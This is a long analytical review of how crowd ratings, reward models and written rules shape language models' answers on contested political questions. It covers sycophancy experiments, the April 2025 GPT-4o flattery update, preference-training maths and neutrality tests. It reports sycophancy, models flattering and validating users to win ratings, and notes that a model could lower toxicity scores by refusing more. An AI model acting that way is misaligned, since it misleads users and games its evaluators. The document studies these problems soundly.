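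In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tried to separate two parts of sycophancy. Some agreeing chatbots supplied facts that supported the participant's view, and others only validated the participant. Attitudes changed mainly because of the facts, while people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings could therefore end up rewarding a model for telling people that their views on immigration are thoughtful, whether or not it gave them any information.

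### Warmth, confidence and length

A critical answer is often less friendly than an agreeing one, so some of the apparent effect of agreement could come from tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and tone together. People rated the objective version less respectful even though it was instructed to be respectful. They may have disliked its wording or found disagreement itself disrespectful.

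Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately in their first experiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. The warmer tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or on whether people thought they were in the right.

A warm tone did seem to weaken the effect of agreement on moral trust, the belief that the adviser is honest and well-meaning. In the preprint, agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points, and a warm tone reduced this advantage by 0.63 points. If the 0.61 applies to the machine-like replies, as it usually would in this type of analysis, people trusted a friendly adviser about as much when it disagreed with them as when it agreed. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.16, and the journal version gives a slightly smaller figure. Still, a developer whose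 model loses trust when it disagrees about a contested question could try changing the tone before the content.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters tended to notice fewer factual errors in answers written assertively. The same could happen with political answers, since many raters won't know, for example, what research has found about the death penalty and murder rates. But a confident tone could also backfire on contested questions, where a reader may take it as a sign that the model has picked a side.

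*I understand your perspective* used software to classify the intentions that replies expressed. The software labeled nearly all the model's replies as expressing trust, often through phrases like the one in the title. Workers preferred the model's reply about as often when the person's reply also expressed trust as when it mainly shared knowledge. This suggests that the polite opening did not fully explain the preference, although with 25 posts for each combination, the study could have detected only a large difference.

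The researchers acknowledge that differences in length may also have influenced the workers, since the model's replies had a maximum length while the human ones ranged from very short to very long. PRISM's participants tended to score longer answers higher, but that was only a correlation.

None of these experiments varied the length or formatting of a political answer while keeping its arguments the same. PARETO limits length and formatting, which makes its comparison of models fairer but means it doesn't measure how much a longer answer would have gained. A test could present the same arguments about abortion in 100 words and in 300, with and without headings, and ask people on each side to rate each version. If they rated the longer version as more balanced, a developer could raise a model's fairness scores by making its answers wordier.

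### What raters expect of a model

Raters may also be influenced by what they know about a model before they read its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 Americans. Each participant used one of six GPT and Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Before using it, they saw a web page with a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a better model from the same family for another third, and a worse one for the rest.

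The page affected first impressions. People who expected a better model than they got rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who expected a worse one. The two groups rated its intelligence at 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, respectively. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the two groups' impressions were closer but still differed.

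People with inflated expectations used weaker models, on average, than people with low expectations. The strongest model in a family could not be presented as a stronger one, so none of the people with inflated expectations used it, and two-thirds used the weakest. Among people with low expectations, two-thirds used the strongest model and none used the weakest. If people had judged only what the models did, the two groups' impressions should have converged and perhaps crossed over, which makes the remaining gap more striking.

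The claim that impressions had little to do with performance is weaker. Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of people's finished work did not predict how their impression of the model changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two scales). Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change well (0.47 and 0.50). But saying that a model exceeded expectations is close to saying that one's impression of it improved, so a strong link isn't surprising.

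GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work, and these scores were also noisy. Their correlation with human judges' scores was only 0.30, and the judges agreed with each other no better. Random error in a measurement makes its relationship with other variables look weaker, so performance may matter more than these coefficients suggest. The scores were still accurate enough to show that stronger models led to better work, but the description on the web page had no significant effect on quality.

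These were collaborative tasks with no political content, so the effect sizes may not apply to ratings of contested answers. The influence of reputation may still carry over. Someone who has read that Grok is right-wing or that ChatGPT is "woke" might look for signs of it in an answer about immigration and find them. The largest differences between groups appeared in the acronym task, which, like questions about values, had no correct answer. However, participants always did that task last, so the effect could have grown with time.

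Westwood's political panel and the PARETO participants didn't know which model had written an answer, which largely rules out this problem. People who click a rating button inside ChatGPT do know, so it could affect their ratings. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity or measuring what raters expect of it, though they note that hiding the name may not help if people recognise the model's style.

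### Advice labelled as human or AI

People who compare a model's advice with a person's may have expectations about AI in general. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by telling some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The replies were identical, and a model had written all of them.

Participants rated replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust than those labelled as AI, and were more willing to ask the same adviser again (0.67 points). The label's effect on quality ratings was about 70% as large as the effect of agreement in the same experiment (0.90 points). The label had no significant effect on how far the reply changed people's minds about who was in the wrong. Participants gave the AI lower ratings but still followed its advice, so a low rating does not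 show that an answer failed to influence the rater.

The result suggests caution about any claim that people prefer either human or AI moral advice, unless the study reports what raters knew about the source. Workers in *I understand your perspective* overwhelmingly chose the model's replies over human ones. That paper cites similar research on pro-vaccination messages, in which people often found the AI-written messages more persuasive, except when they were labelled as AI-written.

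A label matters less when raters compare two models, since it applies to both answers. But in the second experiment, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more influenced when it agreed with them. A model with a reputation for neutrality could therefore affect people's views more when it takes their side, and they might be less likely to notice that it has.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

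The best-known case of sycophancy outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, OpenAI has admitted that some versions of its models were "overly flattering or agreeable".

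In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the new signal had probably combined with other changes to weaken the signal that had previously limited sycophancy. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

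This fits the experimental evidence, but it can't prove that users' ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison in which only the feedback signal differed. The people who click these buttons also choose to do so and know which product they are rating, unlike crowd workers who are paid to judge anonymous answers. OpenAI gave no breakdown by topic, so outsiders can't tell whether users rewarded the model for agreeing with them about abortion or immigration, or mostly for praising their poems and business plans.

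## What training does with contested ratings

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, which sets out both sides of the abortion debate, and 40% prefer answer B, which says that abortion should be legal. Standard preference training on these choices can produce a model that writes answers like A 98% of the time, rather than the roughly 60% a developer might expect. Which answer the model favors can also depend on whether the raters voted or gave scores.

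### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap brings it closer to 100%. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap that fits the data is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

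The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and τ is the weight of the penalty.

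Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the original model gives each half the time. If the new model gives A with probability p, the developer is maximising (apart from a constant)

0.41p − τ[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The maximum is where ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.41/τ, so the odds of A are 1.5 to the power 1/τ. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits and weights.

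| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, weight 1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and smaller weights exaggerate it. This fits the initial findings in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) that standard training may make the spread of a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in a population.

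The 98% figure is idealised. Real reward models estimate the gap with error, developers may stop training before reaching the optimum, and a model can write many variations of both answers. The result also depends on the original model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 37%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum in theory.

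Whether the exaggeration is a problem depends on why 40% of raters chose B, and the reward gap is 0.41 whatever the reason. If A is the better answer and many raters clicked at random, the developer should want A nearly every time. Random clicks pull a split towards 50–50, so a true 70–30 preference would look like 60–40 if half the clicks were random. But if the 40% hold a firm view about what a model should say on abortion, training has almost removed their preferred answer.

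### When votes and scores pick different answers

The PARETO averages that Stray and colleagues report show how much can depend on the format. Suppose a panel is 55% conservative and 45% liberal, and each member judges three of the answers exactly as the average member of their side did. The last column gives the average share of votes each answer would win against the other two.

| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Panel average | Share of votes |
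|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 45% |

If the panel votes, the conservative answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, but if the panel gives scores and the developer averages them, the balanced answer wins. The results differ because a vote doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Conservatives only slightly prefer the conservative answer to the balanced one (by 0.06), while liberals much prefer the balanced one (by 0.21).

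A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would put the conservative answer about 0.13 above the balanced one, and the balanced one about 0.13 above the liberal one. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and the three answers equally likely before training, the trained model would give the conservative answer 75% of the time, the balanced answer 20% and the liberal answer 5%. With a panel that is 55% liberal, the conservative and liberal percentages would swap. But the balanced answer has the highest average score on any panel between about 22% and 78% conservative.

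These votes are hypothetical, since PARETO's participants read only one answer per issue. The result also depends heavily on assuming that everyone votes with their group's average. Suppose instead that individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently for each answer. Then only about 56% of conservatives would prefer the conservative answer to the balanced one, while 69% of liberals would prefer the balanced one. The balanced answer would win that vote by roughly 55% to 45%. Individual variation reverses small average preferences more often than large ones, so the vote count partly reflects how strongly each group feels.

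The example shows that votes and scores can conflict, but not how often they do. The risk of conflict is greatest when each side is nearly unanimous, which is more likely on issues such as abortion than on everyday requests.

### Differences the reward model cannot see

Under the Bradley-Terry model, all raters share one reward for each answer and differ only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when this assumption is false. They call anything that influences a choice but doesn't reach the reward model "hidden context", such as a rater's politics or her reading of the word "helpful".

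They proved that a standard reward model with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count:

Borda count of A = average, over the available answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

This is equivalent to an old voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. The share of votes in the PARETO example gives the same ranking. A developer who trains on pooled comparisons is therefore using a voting rule, probably without having discussed whether it is a good one.

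Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants would benefit users by 1.2 points on average but lose the vote 80% to 20%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would then make the chatbot about a million times more likely to leave the grants out than to mention them.

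More comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, mentioning the grants would be a loss on average, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also showed that, under mild conditions, the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. That assumption is plausible for hurried clicking but not for political opinions, which make a rater like some answers more and others less.

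Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences because it depends on how each rater ranks an answer, not on how much they like it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. Borda count fails the low-income students, but a rule that counted intensity could give control to whoever has the most extreme views. On abortion, a developer might reasonably want each rater to count equally, however strongly they feel.

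Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the PARETO example, the liberals could stop the conservative answer from winning by claiming to prefer the balanced answer to the liberal one. The balanced answer's share of votes would rise from 50% to 72.5%, above the conservative answer's 55%. Crowd workers who can't see how others vote have little reason to plan this. A political group might have more success if it asked its supporters to click the feedback buttons in a public chatbot.

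### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people on Prolific and trained models on different parts of the data to see how much the choice of raters matters. Of the raters, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

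The prompts all concerned gender, and an open model without safety training generated the answers. For some answers, the researchers told it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. One answer to a prompt about why women are such a pain was that they are a blessing to humanity. Raters could easily disagree about whether that is kind or patronising, but most of the debate over abortion or immigration law is about other questions.

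The ratings of an answer varied in 85.3% of cases. This includes cases in which one person chose "agree" and the others "strongly agree", so it doesn't necessarily show deep division. Three raters who picked between those two options at random would differ 75% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which the researchers report for toxicity, is more informative. It shows only modest agreement even within groups: 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters.

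The groups also differed from each other on average.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity 27.9% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness 40.6% lower |

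These percentages come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so reading them as differences in average scores probably overstates the gap. If half of women rated an answer at or above some point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 45% of men did. The model allowed for some raters being stricter than others.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black people's. The gender difference in emotional awareness and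 the political and racial differences in toxicity were not significant.

The direction of the results may seem odd, since conservatives and Black raters had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness. A possible explanation is that generous raters object to fewer answers, so training on their ratings corrects the models less. In that case, the models would have learned how strict each group was rather than what it values.

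### Keeping all the ratings

The rules for handling the ratings had larger effects than the choice of group. The table shows how much each version of the toxicity data reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Training data | Change in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −24.2 |
| Average rating of each answer | −22.9 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −22.5 |
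| All ratings, reduced to two points | −19.8 |
| Majority vote | −15.8 |
| The first rater's rating only | −14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −3.9 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, but averaging them worked about as well as keeping them all. Averaging discards disagreement, since an answer rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same label as one that three people rated 3. The results are therefore better evidence against majority vote than for Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement carries useful information and developers should preserve it. Majority vote is a particularly poor fit for these data because, with about three raters and five options, many answers have no majority.

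The quantity of data may explain some of the other gaps. Few answers had unanimous ratings, so the last version had far less training data, and the two-point version left out neutral ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point one, so the comparison shows what a developer loses by discarding detail but not how people would have rated on a shorter scale.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points, while Group Relative Policy Optimization cut it by only 2.0. The latter method generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

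### Whether less toxicity means better training

Ali and colleagues treat lower toxicity as a sign of better training, although their raters disagreed about toxicity. The study defined it as language that is rude, disrespectful or threatening, or that attacks particular groups. Men and women applied this definition differently, and GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models for toxicity. Its scores matched expert judgements 85% of the time, but that only shows that they reflect the experts' standard.

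Judging models by their toxicity scores favours strict raters. Suppose two people call an answer harmless and a third calls it toxic. Training on the majority vote teaches a model to treat the answer as harmless. A model trained on all three ratings also learns from the objection, so it will probably be more cautious and get a lower toxicity score. A developer who wanted the model to follow majority opinion would see that as a failure.

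The measure also doesn't account for what a model loses by becoming less toxic. A refusal contains no insults, so a model could improve its score by refusing more often. The researchers tested the trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness but not for helpfulness. On a question such as whether transgender women should compete in women's sports, some raters would call an accurate summary of one side's position an attack on a group. Leaving out that summary would make a model look less toxic but also make its answer less informative.

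The measure is reasonable for the worst answers in the dataset. One described at length how a child's murderer should be tortured, which few people of any politics would want a chatbot to write. The larger the share of such answers, the more confidence the results deserve. For contested answers, new raters from each group could rate the trained models' answers, and the researchers could report each group's ratings separately to show whether a method had satisfied both groups or only the stricter one.

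### When several answers are acceptable

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers was acceptable, instead of making them choose one. The 107 prompts covered topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and labour, and three participants judged the answers to each prompt. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer.

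For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards acceptable answers and hides legitimate perspectives. In one example, a user asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

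Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. This result is evidence that people were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that the extra answers reflected different cultural perspectives. The written reasons support the cultural explanation for some prompts, but the published examples are only illustrations.

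Chua and colleagues also report that the first answer won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, even though participants accepted the second more often overall. They see this as a distortion caused by picking one winner. But 44 prompts had a tie for first, so the pattern may mostly reflect how the researchers broke ties.

The researchers trained no model, and they describe picking one winner, whereas a reward model scores every answer. Two answers that raters like equally would get equal rewards and remain equally likely after training. The danger is that training can amplify small differences, turning a 55–45 split into 88–12. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable could help, because a developer who learned that most people accept both answers would have less reason to train the model to avoid one of them.

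### Alternatives to a single reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives a mean and a variance, and another gives a probability for each of several possible scores. An answer that raters disagree about should get a wide range, so the developer knows to look more closely.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version that predicts a probability for each score did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but 13% when they used the low end of its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared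 with 68% for the ordinary model.

On abortion, using the low end of the predicted range would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, which could include the balanced response but also a bland refusal. The range is also only an estimate. The method treats a rater's opinions of two answers as independent, although someone who likes an answer against abortion will probably dislike one in favour of it.

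A model can also learn to predict how opinion divides. For *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), Jo trained a small Llama model on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys, holding some back for testing. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's predictions and people's actual answers fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. This distance measures how much probability has to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to make the two match. Training also had unpredictable side effects. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

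Predictions like these are useful for telling a user that a country is divided on an issue. A chatbot that copied the division in its own answers would be stranger, telling a random 60% of users that abortion should be legal and the rest that it should not. Sorensen and colleagues note that this randomness is not always desirable, and that a model copying a population would also repeat its harmful opinions. Even a perfect match with the population can hide mistakes about groups within it. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and the model reverses the two percentages, but its overall prediction is still exactly right if the groups are the same size.

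Protecting the worst-off group is another possibility. The developer estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the model to maximise the lowest of them:

maximise the minimum, over groups g, of the average reward r_g

Chua and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF as an example of this approach. It would select the balanced answer in the PARETO averages because that answer's lowest approval score is 0.68, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for the one-sided answers. But the developer has to decide which groups count, and scores have to be comparable across groups. If one group gave every answer a low score, its slight preferences would determine which answer was chosen for everyone.

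Personalisation predicts what each user wants, so it doesn't need a common answer. Going by the PARETO averages, it would raise approval by about 0.06 over the balanced answer, but users would mostly hear that they are right. Sorensen and colleagues describe a milder form, steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully takes a perspective when asked, for example to explain how a Catholic opponent of abortion sees the issue. They warn that broad labels can lead to stereotypes and that somebody has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

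The remaining approach, putting several views in one answer, has received less attention than the others. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* classified 29 papers, some under more than one heading, and found 18 cases of matching a population's opinions, 16 of steering and 4 of presenting a range of views. Sorensen and colleagues see a risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that language models struggle to do this.

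Fu and colleagues trained small models to present several views without being asked to. Their reward combines the share of views on a reference list that the answer covers, the share of its views that are distinct from one another, and a small bonus for correct formatting. On an automatic test of coverage, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 after training. Before training, it scored 16.6 with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when told to give several perspectives.

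This approach requires deciding which views belong on the list rather than which answer raters prefer. A language model generated the reference views and people then reviewed them, so a high score doesn't show that the answer represents what people think. Asking people whether they find their own view in the answer, as OvertonBench did, would be a better test.

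## Written rules, experts and model graders

Crowd ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and on contested questions they reflect raters' opinions and random noise as well as the quality of the answer. Developers therefore also write rules for how a model should answer and use other language models to grade the results. Some researchers ask experts instead of crowd workers. These methods can make judgements more consistent, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer on a topic like abortion.

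### Comparing the public with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, including when users ask about politics. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a reference point that outsiders can examine and criticise. This is an advantage over a collection of ratings, because a conservative who thinks ChatGPT handles immigration unfairly can point to the sentence she objects to.

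OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. They each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably want different answers, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. Three of the answers reflected different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

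OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before answering, rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs. If one answer is plainly bad, three of the six pairs include it, and nearly everyone will agree on those. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how it counted agreement, but if it counted by pairs, 60% agreement on the other three would bring the average to about 80%.

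The ranker may also have matched people's rankings for reasons unrelated to the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. GPT-5 might have predicted people's rankings nearly as well without the Model Spec. Ranking the answers with and without it would show how much the rules contributed, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

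Agreement was high on the rules about honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used two methods to look for rule changes that would close these gaps. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

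One adopted change concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, the old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, whatever the topic, politician or party. This seems to clarify the policy more than change it.

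OpenAI did not act on two other preferences. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that participants substantially supported more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and put off the second until it had done more research and product work. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, a separate usage policy, also bars campaigns from using its products to create individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

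Overruling the participants on tailored messages is defensible. One persuasive letter to one voter does little harm, but millions could affect an election, and people can't judge that risk by ranking four answers. But OpenAI also decided which public preferences to act on, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It concentrated on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so the exercise gives little guidance on what a model should do when the public is split over abortion.

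### Voting on principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, had tried a more direct approach in 2023. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on the principles. They used Polis, an online platform for finding points of agreement, and cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the best-supported statements into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. In this kind of training, a language model rather than a crowd worker picks the better of two answers according to the written principles.

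About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's principles emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, while the two models reflected similar political views.

Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and favours statements with support in every group. It multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, so a statement that 60% of both groups support scores 0.36, while one with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19. This stops a majority from imposing its values, but it also removes the statements that divide people most. The constitution included neither a principle that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

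Liberals and conservatives can both vote for the principle of impartiality and still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is impartial. In Collective Constitutional AI, a language model applied the principles and decided such cases, and nobody voted on its interpretation.

### Criteria written by raters

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's survey to connect principles with particular answers. For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and on average they opposed a clear, one-sided stance.

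Criteria like these reveal more about people's reasons than their choice of answer does, but researchers must decide how to combine them. The researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. When someone wrote in their own criterion, only they rated it. A single rating of 10 therefore counted for 10, while an average rating of 4 from 16 people counted for 8.

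A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, which are supposed to be compatible. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Its criteria include keeping a neutral tone without personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A religious parent would probably not consider the second criterion neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the panel.

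In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Combining rankings averages out differences between people, so the higher figure doesn't mean the criteria satisfied people in the minority.

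On the original answers, the full set of criteria matched the combined ranking on only 61% of pairs, even though the people who ranked the answers had also written or rated the criteria. The Model Spec Ranker's agreement rate was about 80%, which is surprising because one would expect people's own criteria to predict their rankings better than a company document does. The two figures may not use the same measure, and the scoring formula is crude. The gap also fits the suspicion that GPT-5 drew on what it had already learned about human preferences.

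### Experts in 15 countries

Experts may know things about an issue that crowd workers and a company's staff don't. For the Media and Journalism Research Center's study *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on two topics in each of 15 countries, such as caste in India and immigration in Britain. One group of experts wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A second group used these texts for orientation and scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

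The chatbots generally did well on neutrality and tone but less well on balance, which averaged 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. The experts noticed omissions that most crowd workers would miss. The chatbots described the structure of Romania's health system accurately but largely left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that dominate the debate there. They often omitted the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that are central to the dispute over French secularism.

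But experts have opinions too. The study criticises several chatbots for concentrating on the far right when describing extremism in France and paying less attention to the far left, Islamist networks and state overreach. How much attention each deserves is a political question in France. One of the Indonesian topics was "Jokowi clinging to power", a hostile description of former president Joko Widodo's influence. His supporters might have chosen a different title and scored the paragraphs differently.

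The published report gives no figure for agreement between experts, though it acknowledges that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently. Each answer may have received only one score. The country averages the report quotes for the four criteria all fit multiples of 1/16, as they would if each of the eight chatbots got one whole-number score on each of the two topics. In that case, a low average for a country could come from strict evaluators as easily as from poor answers.

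Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because the same experts presumably scored all eight. However, the experts also asked the questions, so they probably knew which chatbot they were scoring, and its reputation could have influenced them.

### Developers' neutrality tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published automated tests of political neutrality in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry of the same name that reproduces part of the announcement.

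A language model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased) on five kinds of bias. The Decoder lists these as dismissing the user's viewpoint, reinforcing it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, favouring one side of an ambiguous topic, and refusing political questions without good reason. Under this standard, an answer that abortion should be legal is biased, however well argued. An unjustified refusal is also biased, though judging answers by slant alone could miss it.

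OpenAI found that its models stayed near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts. Strongly liberal prompts tended to produce more bias than conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller in GPT-5 than in earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

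Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposite sides of an issue, such as one for an essay defending abortion rights and one for an essay opposing them. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether a model gives both requests equally thorough and willing help. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

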